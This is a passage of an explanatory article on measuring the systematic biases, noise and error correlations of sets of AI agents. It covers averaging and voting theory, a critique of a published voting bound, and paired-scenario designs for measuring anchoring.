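# Measuring the diversity of systematic biases across a set of AI agents

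## Bias, noise and diversity in a set of AI agents

People often give the same task to several AI models. They average the models' forecasts, take a majority verdict, let each office use its own model, or have some models grade the work of others. Much of this practice relies on the wisdom-of-crowds argument that individual mistakes partly cancel when they point in different directions. Adding more models does not cancel mistakes that point in the same direction. Finding out whether a particular set of models errs in different directions requires measurement, and that means distinguishing a few terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

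Here, an *agent* is an AI model together with its instructions, settings and tools, counted as one decision-maker. The same model with two different sets of instructions is therefore two agents. An *item* is one question, case or decision given to the agents.

### Bias and noise in one agent

In an invented example, a city's works department asks several agents to estimate the costs of forty finished projects, half of them roads and half software systems, whose actual costs it knows. It runs every agent five times on each project. One road cost $10 million. Agent A's five estimates for it are 7.8, 8.1, 8.0, 7.9 and 8.2 million, and Agent B's are 7, 13, 9, 12 and 9 million. A averages 8 million, a signed error of −20%, and a sixth run would very likely be close to 8 million too. B averages exactly 10 million, but any single estimate from it is unreliable.

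If A also falls about a fifth short on the other projects, it has a *systematic bias*, an error in a consistent direction that remains after averaging over repeated runs. B's problem is *noise*, the variation in an agent's answers between runs on the same item, which averaging over more runs reduces. Human estimates are noisy too. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein mention software developers whose estimates for the same task, made on two separate days, differed by 71% on average.

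JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as the component that "in replicate measurements remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". The second half of that definition matters here because many biases appear only on some kinds of item. An agent C might come out 15% too high on roads and 15% too low on software, with an overall average error of zero. A department that looked only at that average would call the agent unbiased, even though its error on the next road is predictable.

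A simple decomposition keeps the pieces apart. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, write the signed error of run *k* on item *j* as

e(j,k) = μ + c(j) + u(j,k)

where μ is the model's overall bias, c(j) is the further error that all its runs on item *j* have in common, and u(j,k) is the noise of one run. When c(j) has the same sign across most items of a recognisable kind, such as roads, the agent has a bias on that kind of item. They applied this to 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities one can only estimate. Each model answered each question about 350 times. The item term c(j) accounted for a median of 91% of the variance in a model's errors, and noise for the rest. These were mostly small models with their reasoning modes switched off,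 so the percentage may not carry over to stronger ones, but it does show how little there can be for repeated runs to remove.

A bias can also be large on one kind of item and absent on a closely related one. Bolzoni and Capraro (*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, 2026) asked ten models to rate, from 1 to 7, whether it would be acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 7 in every run about torturing a woman, torturing a man or abusing a man, but averaged 1.48 about abusing a woman. A test with only the torture questions would have found no gender gap in this model.

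An agent's *bias profile* lists each measured bias with its sign and size. Agent C's profile, for example, is +15% on roads and −15% on software. This is more useful than a single "bias score" per agent, which loses these details. *CogBias* (2026) tested three models on four families of cognitive bias, and the models' ranking changed from one family to the next.

Running each agent several times on each item helps distinguish errors specific to the item from random variation between runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by a language model, uses three runs for this reason. Setting the temperature (the control for randomness in a model's output) to zero does not always remove this variation. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) ran each model 25 times at temperature zero and still found substantial variation in the larger ones. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*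 (2026), by contrast, 40% of the repeated question-and-form combinations gave identical answers even at a temperature of one. Consistent answers are not necessarily accurate, however: *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which audited models as judges of computer code, describes cases where a strong cue in the text made an uncertain judge consistently wrong.

Kahneman and his co-authors use "noise" in a broader sense than the one above, for any unwanted variation between judgments, including variation between people. The strategy+business article *How noisy is your company* summarises their three types. "Occasion noise" is variation within one person and corresponds to noise as defined above. "Level noise" is the difference between people's average answers, which in the terms used here is a spread of biases. "Pattern noise" is the difference in how people respond to particular cases, and corresponds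 roughly to differences between bias profiles.

### Two properties of a set

The *shared bias* of a set of agents is the average of its members' biases, and averaging their answers does not remove it. The *spread of biases* is how much the members' biases differ from one another, excluding measurement noise. You cannot infer one from the other, as four invented teams of cost estimators show (biases in percent of true cost).

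| Team | Biases of its four agents | Shared bias | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 0, 0, +1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2 | −21, −20, −20, −19 | −20 | 0.7 |
| 3 | −30, −10, +10, +30 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 4 | −50, −30, −10, +10 | −20 | 22.4 |

Team 1 has almost no diversity and does not need any. Team 3's four agents are poor estimators, but their average is right over many projects. Team 4 is just as diverse as Team 3, yet its average is still a fifth too low, no better than that of the near-identical agents in Team 2. Errors cancel to the extent that the biases fall on both sides of the truth, so a large spread does not guarantee that they will.

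The table has a blind spot. Four agents like C would give a row of zeros and look even better than Team 1, although all four overprice every road and underprice every software system. One has to work out both properties for each kind of item. Fortuna and Bertalanič's models make the point with real data: on quantities below a million all 15 overestimated, and on quantities above a billion all 15 underestimated. (Even so, the straight-line trend with size explained only a median of 17% of the item-level error. Most of what a model got wrong on particular items followed no such simple rule.)

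Both properties can also change from one bias to another for the same agents, so a claim that a set is diverse needs to specify the bias. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) examined how four models pitch explanations to students of different backgrounds. All four showed a bias by family income, with effects from 0.21 to 0.81 standard deviations. On disability, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were biased in one direction in nearly all conditions, while GPT-OSS-20B was biased in the opposite direction.

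Another experiment by Bolzoni and Capraro comes close to Team 3. They gave the ten models short phrases in the style of a young child, on topics such as dolls or action figures, and asked each model to imagine the writer. They counted how often each model went against the stereotype in each direction. Subtracting one rate from the other gives each model a signed lean, from −0.30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (towards boys) to +0.23 for Mistral Small 4 (towards girls). The ten leans average about −0.04. Five of them were not distinguishable from zero, so some of the range is measurement noise, but the significant leans go in both directions.

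One can measure the noise in a set of agents and the spread of their biases without knowing the right answers, but not the bias they all share. Kahneman and colleagues illustrate this with the back of a shooting target, where the scatter of the holes is visible but the bull's-eye is not, so one cannot tell whether the whole cluster is off. The model of AI judges in *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) has this limitation built in, because it defines each judge's offset as its distance from the panel's average, and that average includes any bias the whole panel shares. The paper's five judges gave the same small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, mean scores from 5.99 to 8.39 on a ten-point scale. Some judges are therefore more lenient than others, but finding out whether all five are too lenient requires human or expert scores, just as the works department needs projects with known final costs.

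### Differences that are easy to mistake for diversity of biases

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) lists robustness to error, a plurality of norms or preferences, and novelty as reasons to want diversity from AI models. Only robustness to error requires biases that differ, and a set of agents can vary widely in other ways while sharing the same biases.

Agents can give very different answers and still have the same bias, and opinions are the clearest case. On the questions about abuse and torture, Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot answered 1 in every run and DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 7 in every run, the widest disagreement possible on that scale. But all three treated women and men identically, so each had a measured gender bias of zero.

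Differences in wording or method are weaker evidence of different biases than they seem. Two agents can justify a cost estimate in quite different prose and arrive at the same wrong figure. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of four models from 0.4 to 1.0, the spread of answers within a team more than quadrupled, but the team's error changed by about 1% at most, so the added variation was noise. In a smaller trial, they altered one model's internal activations to push some copies towards working down from large totals and others towards building up from single units. This changed the answers but not the team's error. Giving each agent a different template for breaking down the problem reduced the team's error by 4.6%, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing several interventions at once. Different instructions may well produce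 different biases, but this has to be checked by measurement.

Skill is how often or how nearly an agent is right, and it is separate from bias, the direction in which the agent errs. The 15 models in the Fermi study differed considerably in skill, with between 12% and 34% of their answers within the right order of magnitude, but they all erred in the same direction on small quantities and on large ones.

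A buyer who takes models from three companies has some reason to hope for three different sets of biases, but this needs testing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that one Google model and one model from the firm Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong. Models from the same company can also have different biases. Copilot, which runs on some model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, rated abuse of a woman and abuse of a man both at 1, while OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 rated them 1.04 and 6.10. This is one more reason to define an agent by its model, instructions and settings together.

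### Three uses of a set

What one needs to know about a set depends on what it is for.

The most familiar use of a set of agents is to combine their answers into one, by averaging cost estimates or counting votes. Only the combined answer then has consequences, so Team 3 would serve the department well over many projects even though its individual members estimate badly. The summary has to describe the error of the combined answer, which depends on the agents' shared bias and on how strongly their errors correlate across items.

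Agents may also decide separately about the same people, as when several employers screen the same applicants, each with its own agent. One employer's leniency does not make another's harshness fairer, and an applicant risks being rejected by all of them. Average bias is the wrong summary here because it could be zero while the same people were rejected everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. It divides the observed rate of systemic failures by the rate expected if each decision-maker's failures were independent, which is the product of the individual failure rates. A value of 1 means systemic failures are no more common than expected by chance. Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If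 20 firms decided independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75 to the twentieth power). When the firms used various language models, the figure was around 20%, some sixty times as high. Part of the excess may be justified, since some applicants may suit none of the jobs, and the ratio does not distinguish deserved rejections from mistaken ones.

The third use is grading, where some agents assess the work of others. If an agent that underprices roads by 30% checks the estimate of one that underprices them by 25%, the estimate will look slightly too high. So the summary must relate each grader's errors to those of the agent it grades. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to grade the others, and every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A panel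 of graders combines its members' answers, so it also matters how their errors relate to one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges carried about as much independent information as two, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, 5.1% of the total. Even graders that err independently of each other could favour one agent if most of them happen to share its mistakes.

### The order of work

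The works department would first run each agent repeatedly on projects of known cost, then use the results to estimate the agent's bias profile and noise. It needs the noise estimate before it compares agents, because even two identical agents will differ slightly in their averages over five runs, and the department would otherwise mistake that difference for diversity. Every figure in a bias profile is uncertain, as JCGM's definition of "measurement bias" as an *estimate* of a systematic error makes clear. From the profiles, the department can calculate the agents' shared bias and the spread of their biases for each kind of project.

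Profiles are averages, so two agents with equal averages may make mistakes on the same projects or on different ones. The next step is to measure, project by project, how often and how closely the agents' mistakes coincide. Agents that are otherwise independent will still fail together on a hard project, so the raw figure has to be compared with a baseline, which is the amount of agreement expected from independent agents given such facts as their accuracy or the difficulty of the items. The choice of baseline can change the result. When Jo and colleagues added item difficulty to the baseline, much of the excess agreement that earlier studies had found shrank, and some of it became slightly negative.

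The department can then summarize the set in the way its use requires. The last step is to test the agents as a group on projects not used in the earlier measurements, and compare the group's actual error with the error predicted from the summary.

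## Why a group's result depends on how its errors are spread

To predict a group's error from its members' errors, the works department must know how it will combine their answers. Averages follow an exact rule that takes a few lines to derive. Votes have no equally simple rule, and some conclusions that hold for averages are false for votes.

### Averaged estimates

Suppose three agents estimate the cost of a project at 108, 110 and 112, and the true cost is 100. Their average is 110, so the group's squared error is 100. If they had instead estimated 92, 110 and 88, each agent would be just as far from the truth, but the average would be 96.7 and the squared error only 11.1.

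To get the general rule, write θ for the true value, s_i for agent *i*'s estimate and c for the average of all the estimates. Each agent's error has two parts:

s_i − θ = (s_i − c) + (c − θ)

Square both sides and average over the agents. The cross term, 2(s_i − c)(c − θ), disappears because deviations from an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(c − θ)² = average of (s_i − θ)² − average of (s_i − c)²

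The group's squared error therefore equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates.

| Errors of the three agents | Average squared error | Variance of the estimates | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8, +10, +12 | 102.7 | 2.7 | 100 |
| −8, +10, −12 | 102.7 | 91.6 | 11.1 |
| +8, +10, +42 | 642.7 | 242.7 | 400 |

*Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (Krogh and Vedelsby, 1994) derived this result for groups of neural networks and called the variance term the "ambiguity", so machine-learning researchers know the result as the ambiguity decomposition. Social scientists know it as the diversity prediction theorem, Scott Page's name for it. His slides apply it to Francis Galton's contest, in which visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The average squared error of the guesses was 2,956.0 and their variance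 was 2,955.4, so the squared error of the crowd's average was 0.6. A typical guess was about 54 pounds off, while the average of all the guesses was less than one pound off.

Because a variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the average squared error of its members, although it can easily be larger than that of the best member. As Krogh and Vedelsby stress, calculating the variance does not require knowing the true value, so the department can calculate it for a project that nobody has built yet. The variance also sets a minimum for the members' average squared error. Estimates of 92, 110 and 88 have a variance of 91.6, so whatever the project ends up costing, the agents' root-mean-square error will be at least 9.6. When estimates agree closely, this minimum is close to zero and does not show whether the agents are accurate.

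The third row shows that a more diverse group can be less accurate, which readers of the theorem often miss. Moving one agent's error from +12 to +42 makes the group far more diverse but also quadruples its squared error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) makes the general point that the more diverse of two sets is more accurate only if both have the same average error, and that raising diversity often raises that average too.

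The guarantee also depends on the rule for scoring errors. The blog post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* treats Page's theorem as a rearrangement of a standard statistical identity, and connects the benefit of averaging to the convexity of squared error (each further unit of error adds a larger penalty than the last). Under other scoring rules, averaging can hurt. For example, if the department accepts any estimate within 10% of the true cost, and three agents have errors of 0, 0 and +45%, two of them pass, but the average of their estimates is 15% too high and fails.

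### How much of the disagreement comes from bias

The identity holds for any single set of estimates, and those contain noise as well as bias. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, separate the two. Leaving aside any randomness in the true values themselves, they write

expected error of the group = average bias + average variance − diversity

For squared error, "average bias" is the mean of the agents' squared biases, "average variance" is their mean noise variance, and "diversity" is the expected variance of the answers around the group's average. Wood and colleagues mostly consider models that differ because they were trained on different samples of data, but the algebra is the same when the randomness comes from rerunning an agent.

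Diversity in this sense is not the same as the spread of biases. Four copies of one agent have identical biases, yet if each has independent noise with a variance of 100, their answers will show an average variance of 75 around their mean. That disagreement cancels three quarters of the noise and none of the bias. To see what happens to the biases one has to apply the identity to the agents' long-run average answers, which gives

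(shared bias)² = average squared bias − (spread of biases)²

Wood and colleagues call the last term the "disparity". It explains the results of the teams in the earlier table of cost estimators. Team 3's biases of −30, −10, +10 and +30 have an average square of 500 and a squared spread of 500, so the difference is 0. Team 4's biases have the same spread but an average square of 900, so the difference is 400, which is the square of the team's 20% shortfall.

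### What more agents cannot remove

So far the number of agents has been fixed. Suppose that each agent's error varies from project to project around its own bias with variance σ², and that the errors of every two agents have correlation ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For *n* agents that means *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

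variance of the group's error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding agents shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first. The table below gives the group's typical error (the square root of this variance) when each agent's typical error is 20%.

| Number of agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 13.7% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
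| 100 | 2.0% | 9.1% | 14.2% |
| No limit | 0% | 8.9% | 14.1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten agents gives almost all the improvement that averaging can give, and even an unlimited number does no better than two independent agents would. Any shared bias adds its square to the expected squared error, so if the whole set also underprices by 20%, that error can't fall below 400 plus the first term.

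Repeated runs of one model are an extreme case. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the item term accounted for a median of 91% of the variance. This amounts to a correlation of 0.91 between runs, so extra runs could remove at most the remaining 9%.

Real pairs of agents do not all have the same correlation, but this hardly matters for averages. Ueda and Nakano's decomposition, which Wood and colleagues compare with their own, replaces σ² with the average variance and ρσ² with the average covariance between pairs. The department can therefore predict the error of an average from biases, variances and pairwise covariances alone, but it needs more than pairwise figures to predict the error of a vote.

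### Condorcet's theorem and correlated votes

The Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, 2023) states his theorem for an odd number of voters who choose between two alternatives, vote independently and are all equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. As such a group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises toward certainty. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3) and 92.2% of the time with eleven.

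Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) write that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence premise, which they can do without talking to each other. The chapter *Jury Theorems* points out that one alternative is usually easier to recognise than the other, as when guilt is easier to detect than innocence. Voters then tend to be right or wrong together.

When agents share a bias towards one answer, majority voting can amplify it and make the group less accurate than a single agent. Suppose that agents have to say whether a project will exceed its budget, and that half of all projects do. Every agent recognises 95% of the overruns but only 45% of the projects that stay within budget, so each is right 70% of the time. The agents err independently within each kind of project. Three of them reach a correct majority 70.9% of the time, eleven only 68.3%, and a very large group 50%, because its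 majority predicts an overrun every time.

According to *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026), Ladha showed in 1992 that positive correlation weakens Condorcet's theorem by reducing the effective number of independent votes. The statistician Philip Boland had studied dependence in majority systems in 1989. A model with an opinion leader shows how much the degree of dependence matters. If everyone is right 70% of the time and each follower's vote has correlation *r* with the leader's, then each follower is right with probability 0.7(1 − *r*) when the leader is wrong. At *r* = 0.2 that probability is 56%, so a large group still overrules its leader. At *r* = 0.4 it is 42%, so a large group is wrong whenever its leader is, which is 30% of the time.

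Later results show that a correlation figure alone does not determine how accurate a group is. Kaniovski (2008) proves two theorems for juries of equally competent members. The first shows that positive correlation lowers the jury's accuracy, and that adding members can lower accuracy further until the jury reaches a certain size, after which adding more raises it. The second identifies a family of cases in which correlation has no effect on accuracy. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule still converges on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. In the budget example, the average covariance stays the same however many agents vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's theorem with a more modest one, in which large groups are fallible but better than small ones, under premises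 they consider defensible. The budget example must also break those premises, since three agents do better than eleven there.

### Three agents and ten items

Three agents each answer ten yes-or-no items and each gets seven right, so there are nine errors to spread across the items. The majority answer to an item is wrong when at least two agents get it wrong.

| Items that each agent gets wrong | Error correlation of the three pairs | Majority right on |
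|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3}, {4,5,6}, {7,8,9} | −0.43, −0.43, −0.43 | 10 |
| {1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7} | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 9 |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {5,6,7} | 0.52, −0.43, −0.43 | 8 |
| {1,2,4}, {1,3,5}, {2,3,6} | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 7 |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,3} | 1, 1, 1 | 7 |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {3,4,5} | 0.52, 0.05, 0.05 | 6 |

The majority can be right on anywhere from six to ten items. It gets an item wrong only when at least two agents do, so nine errors can make it wrong on at most four items.

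Three identical agents do exactly as well together as any one of them does alone. The agents in the last row differ from one another and do worse as a group. Their errors fall two to an item, which is just enough to make the group wrong each time, whereas the identical agents make three errors on every item they get wrong, one more than is needed.

The two rows with correlations of 0.05 are a bigger problem for predicting a vote from pairwise statistics. All the agents are equally accurate and all the correlations are equal, yet one majority is right on nine items and the other on seven. In the better case, all three agents get the same item wrong, so the majority is wrong only on that item. In the worse case, each pair of agents shares an error on a different item, so the majority is wrong on three.

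### Why votes have no such identity

When a group averages its agents' answers, the benefit of diversity is a variance that one can calculate without knowing the truth. Wood and colleagues prove that no such quantity exists for answers scored simply as right or wrong, whatever rule combines them. Their proof needs only one item, on which 60% of the agents answer "1" and 40% answer "2". If the group's answer is "1" and that is correct, the average agent's error rate is 0.4 and the group's is zero, a gain of 0.4. If "2" is correct instead, the average agent's error rate is 0.6 and the group's is 1, a loss of 0.4. If another rule made "2" the group's answer, the same votes would bring a gain or a loss of 0.6. Under either rule, whether the disagreement helps depends on which answer is correct, even though the votes are the same.

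Wood and colleagues cite Brown and Kuncheva's distinction between "good" and "bad" diversity in votes between two alternatives. Diversity is good when the majority is right, because the outvoted agents' mistakes do no damage, and bad when the majority is wrong, because the outvoted agents' correct answers have no effect. The majority's error rate equals the average individual error rate, minus the minority's share of the vote on items the majority gets right, plus the minority's share on items the majority gets wrong. Both shares are summed over the items in question and divided by the total number of items.

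In the last row of the table, the majority outvotes one mistaken agent on item 5 and one correct agent on each of items 1 to 4. Its error rate is therefore 0.3 − 0.1 × ⅓ + 0.4 × ⅓ = 0.4, which matches the four items it gets wrong. In the first row, the majority outvotes a mistaken agent in all nine disagreements, and the error rate falls from 0.3 to zero.

The difficulty comes from the scoring and does not affect every choice between categories. If agents give probabilities and the department scores them with the logarithmic rule, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, there is again an exact decomposition with a diversity term that does not depend on the right answer. This requires combining the answers with the normalised geometric mean, which for two outcomes means averaging the log-odds. Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.97 then combine to about 0.90, whereas their ordinary average is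 0.835. The ordinary average still never scores worse than its members do on average, but how much it gains depends on the right answer.

### Why the most diverse set is not the best

Krogh and Vedelsby wrote, "We want the networks to disagree!" But they added that individual errors must not rise, a condition that is hard to meet. Wood and colleagues trained groups of small neural networks and groups of larger ones to recognise handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the larger ones performed better as a group because their lower individual bias and variance outweighed the small networks' extra diversity.

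Diversity explains a group's improvement well only when little else changes. When Wood and colleagues added members of the same kind to a group, individual bias and variance stayed constant, and diversity tracked the group's advantage over its average member almost perfectly (r² above 0.99). When they instead fixed the group at ten decision trees and varied the trees' depth, which changes how good each tree is, r² dropped to about 0.59. A department that chose its agents by diversity alone would ignore individual bias and variance, which also affect the group's error, and could reach a very high diversity score by adding an agent that answers at random.

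The value of diversity also depends on how the group combines its answers. Maryanskyy and colleagues compared teams of language models with a single model on 42 tasks, where a win rate of 0.5 means no advantage. A diverse team that decided by majority vote had a win rate of 0.496. When AI judges selected the best answer from the diverse team instead, the win rate rose to 0.810, compared with 0.512 when judges chose among the outputs of identical models. These figures overstate the benefit of selection, because the judging that picked the answers was not fully separate from the judging that scored them. With fully independent judges, the ranking stayed the same, but the win rates shrank by 53 to 67%. Most of the tasks were also poorly suited to voting, because open-ended answers rarely match closely enough to be counted together.

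### A shortcut that is not a bound

Someone who knows the agents' accuracy and their error correlation may still want a quick estimate for a vote. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, offer one. They work at Lyzr, a company that presents the system as a way to reach industrial reliability by having several models vote on every small step of a task. If *p* is each agent's error rate, ρ the error correlation and P the error rate of a majority of independent agents, they claim that

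error rate of the majority ≤ (1 − ρ)P + ρp

The proof assumes that with probability ρ all the agents are right or wrong together, so the vote fails as often as one agent does, and that otherwise they err independently. The formula is exact under these assumptions. But errors can have the same correlation without following this pattern, and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

The ten-item table contains two counterexamples to the formula. With *p* = 0.3 and P = 0.216, the formula gives at most 0.3 for any correlation between 0 and 1, but the majority in the last row is wrong on 40% of the items. The formula also fails when all the correlations are equal. It gives 22% for the two rows at 0.05 (more exactly 0.048), but their actual error rates are 10% and 30%. It is further off in the budget example, where the agents have an error correlation of 0.30. There it predicts that a majority of eleven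 will be wrong 14.4% of the time, but the actual rate is 31.7%.

Patel and colleagues derive a "tolerance" from their formula and conclude that eleven agents with a 5% error rate could have a correlation (ρ) of about 0.99 and still meet the Six Sigma standard of 3.4 errors per million. This does not follow even if one accepts the formula, because they solve for the smallest permissible value of 1 − ρ but report it as the largest permissible ρ. Even eleven fully independent agents would miss the target, with about 5.8 errors per million. Thirteen would meet it only if their correlation stayed below roughly 0.00005.

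Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at about 0.08. The term ρp is then 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, and it does not shrink as the panel grows. They report 3.4 errors per million from their evaluation, but their formula cannot give that figure with this correlation. They also concede that voting cannot correct errors that all the agents share.

Counting errors, as in the ten-item example, gives a bound that holds however the errors are arranged. An odd number *n* of agents, each with error rate *p*, make *np* errors per item on average, and the majority is wrong only when at least (*n* + 1)/2 of them err on the same item. The majority's error rate therefore cannot exceed 2*np*/(*n* + 1). For thirteen agents with a 5% error rate, the bound is 9.3%, nearly twice the error rate of a single agent. A tighter bound requires evidence about how often several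 agents fail on the same items.

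## Measuring the biases of each agent

A bias profile can only contain biases that someone has tested for. Psychologists have identified many candidates, so the works department should start by asking what might distort its own decisions. Its project files often contain an old budget figure, so one concern is *anchoring*, where an agent's estimate shifts towards a number it has already seen. Agents that advise on whether to finish a troubled project may be swayed by the money already spent, and agents that choose among bids may be swayed by the order of the bids.

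Human biases are a poor guide to the direction of an agent's biases. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six biases found in people. Only anchoring ran in the human direction in all seven models. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses, ran the opposite way on average, scoring −0.336 on a scale from −1 to +1. A measure of bias therefore needs a sign to show direction, because a test that only checks for the human error would miss this reversal.

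### What counts as a biased answer

The department needs a standard to compare the agents' answers with. Where it knows the truth, as with finished projects, it can use that. For some questions, it can calculate the correct answer. Suppose that 1% of bridges have a hidden defect, and that an inspection detects 90% of the defects but also raises a false alarm on 10% of sound bridges. After an alarm, the probability of a defect is 8.33%, so an agent that answers 60% is too high by about 52 percentage points. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) uses the same percentages to test how models handle base rates.

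When nobody knows the right answer, we can still measure bias by comparing an agent's answers to two versions of a case that deserve the same answer. Kraishan's test does this by measuring how far an irrelevant detail moves the answer. It does not check whether either answer is correct, so an agent that estimates every project at double its true cost could still pass. The detail must be irrelevant, because an agent may be right to respond to a relevant one. Jhang, for example, presents the same number to a model either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Moving towards the number is a bias when it is random but may be sensible when the source is reliable.

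The remaining option is an agreed norm, which is easier to dispute. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) counts it as biased to choose a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average, although a cautious person might reasonably prefer the sure coins. It also counts it as biased to guess that, of two people, the one in overalls is the electrician and the one in a dress shirt is the therapist, although clothes are some evidence of a person's job. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) separates questions about preferences from questions about beliefs, which helps because only beliefs can be false. A department that relies on a norm should write it down before it sees any answers.

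### Building paired scenarios

To test for anchoring, the department writes two versions of a project description that differ only in an irrelevant number. A common method is to ask the agent whether the answer is above or below that number, and then ask for an estimate. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) quotes a pair from a widely used benchmark. In the control version, the question is what share of a budget to allocate. The treatment version adds a question before it, which is whether the share should be more than 74%.

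Even a carefully matched pair of inputs can differ in more than the suspected cause of a bias. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a record of failed work makes an agent persist with a wrong approach. A long record might affect an agent simply because it is long, so they compared it with a neutral record in the same format whose length was within 5% of the original. *CogBias* had a similar problem with classifiers trained to detect signs of bias in models' internal activations. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate, but only because they had learned to detect an extra instruction in the control prompts.

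The order and labels of the options can create an apparent bias or hide a real one. The three models in *CogBias* picked the first option in 77 to 79% of its opinion questions, against 36.8% expected by chance. If the unbiased answer always came first, this habit would look like resistance to bias. The department should reverse the options and swap their labels in half of the trials. According to *Shachi* (2025), the benchmark that Itzhak and colleagues use, with 30 biases and 200 scenarios, also reverses its options. Every run should start in a fresh session so that the agent never sees both versions in one session, and the two versions should be mixed in random order over the testing period.

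For answers on a numbered scale, Kraishan computes the signed effect as

s = k × (mean answer to treatment − mean answer to control) / (number of options − 1)

where k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means movement in the human direction. With eleven options, a shift from an average of 5 to an average of 6.5 gives a score of 0.15.

### The anchoring index

Cost estimates have no fixed scale, so the natural yardstick is the distance between the anchors. Suppose an agent estimates the cost of a project several times after seeing an irrelevant 100 and several times after seeing an irrelevant 200 (all in millions of dollars). Its mean estimates are 130 and 160. The index is

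(160 − 130) / (200 − 100) = 0.30

The estimate therefore moved 30% as far as the anchor did. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved as far as the anchor. The anchors should be far enough apart to have a measurable effect. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) sets them near the 15th and 85th percentiles, and Jhang sets them at the true value multiplied by 1.5 and divided by 1.5. Jhang also takes logarithms of all four numbers, which suits projects whose costs range from thousands to billions. The logarithmic index in this example is also 0.30.

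The department also needs runs without any anchor, because the index does not separate the effects of the two anchors. If those runs average 150, the low anchor lowered the estimate by 20 and the high anchor raised it by 10.

An agent can also have a low index without having sound judgment. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models had to count the errors in a text after the prompt had suggested a number. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed the suggested number closely. Gemini 3.1's counts hardly changed, but they were too low whatever number the prompt suggested. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports earlier findings that models can resist an anchor when they are confidently wrong, and follow one when they are accurate but unsure. The profile should therefore report the index alongside the agent's ordinary error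 on projects of known cost.

### Why fifty runs are not fifty pieces of evidence

Suppose the two means came from fifty runs on one project, 25 with each anchor, and the estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 20. Each mean has a standard error of 20/√25 = 4, so the standard error of their difference is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7. Dividing by the anchors' difference of 100 gives a standard error of 0.057 for the index, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.19 to 0.41.

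That interval applies only to this project. The project's description may be unusually vague, leaving the agent little besides the anchor to rely on. All fifty runs use the same description, so more runs would not average out its effect, just as adding agents does not average out an error they share. To estimate how susceptible the agent is to anchors in general, the department has to account for differences between projects.

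Suppose that the agent's true index varies between projects with a standard deviation of 0.18. With *m* projects and *r* runs per anchor on each, the standard error of the average index is

√[(0.18² + 2 × 20² / (*r* × 100²)) / *m*]

The first term inside the brackets comes from differences between projects, and the second from noise between runs.

| Projects | Runs per anchor on each | Total runs | Standard error |
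|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 1 | 50 | 0.07 |

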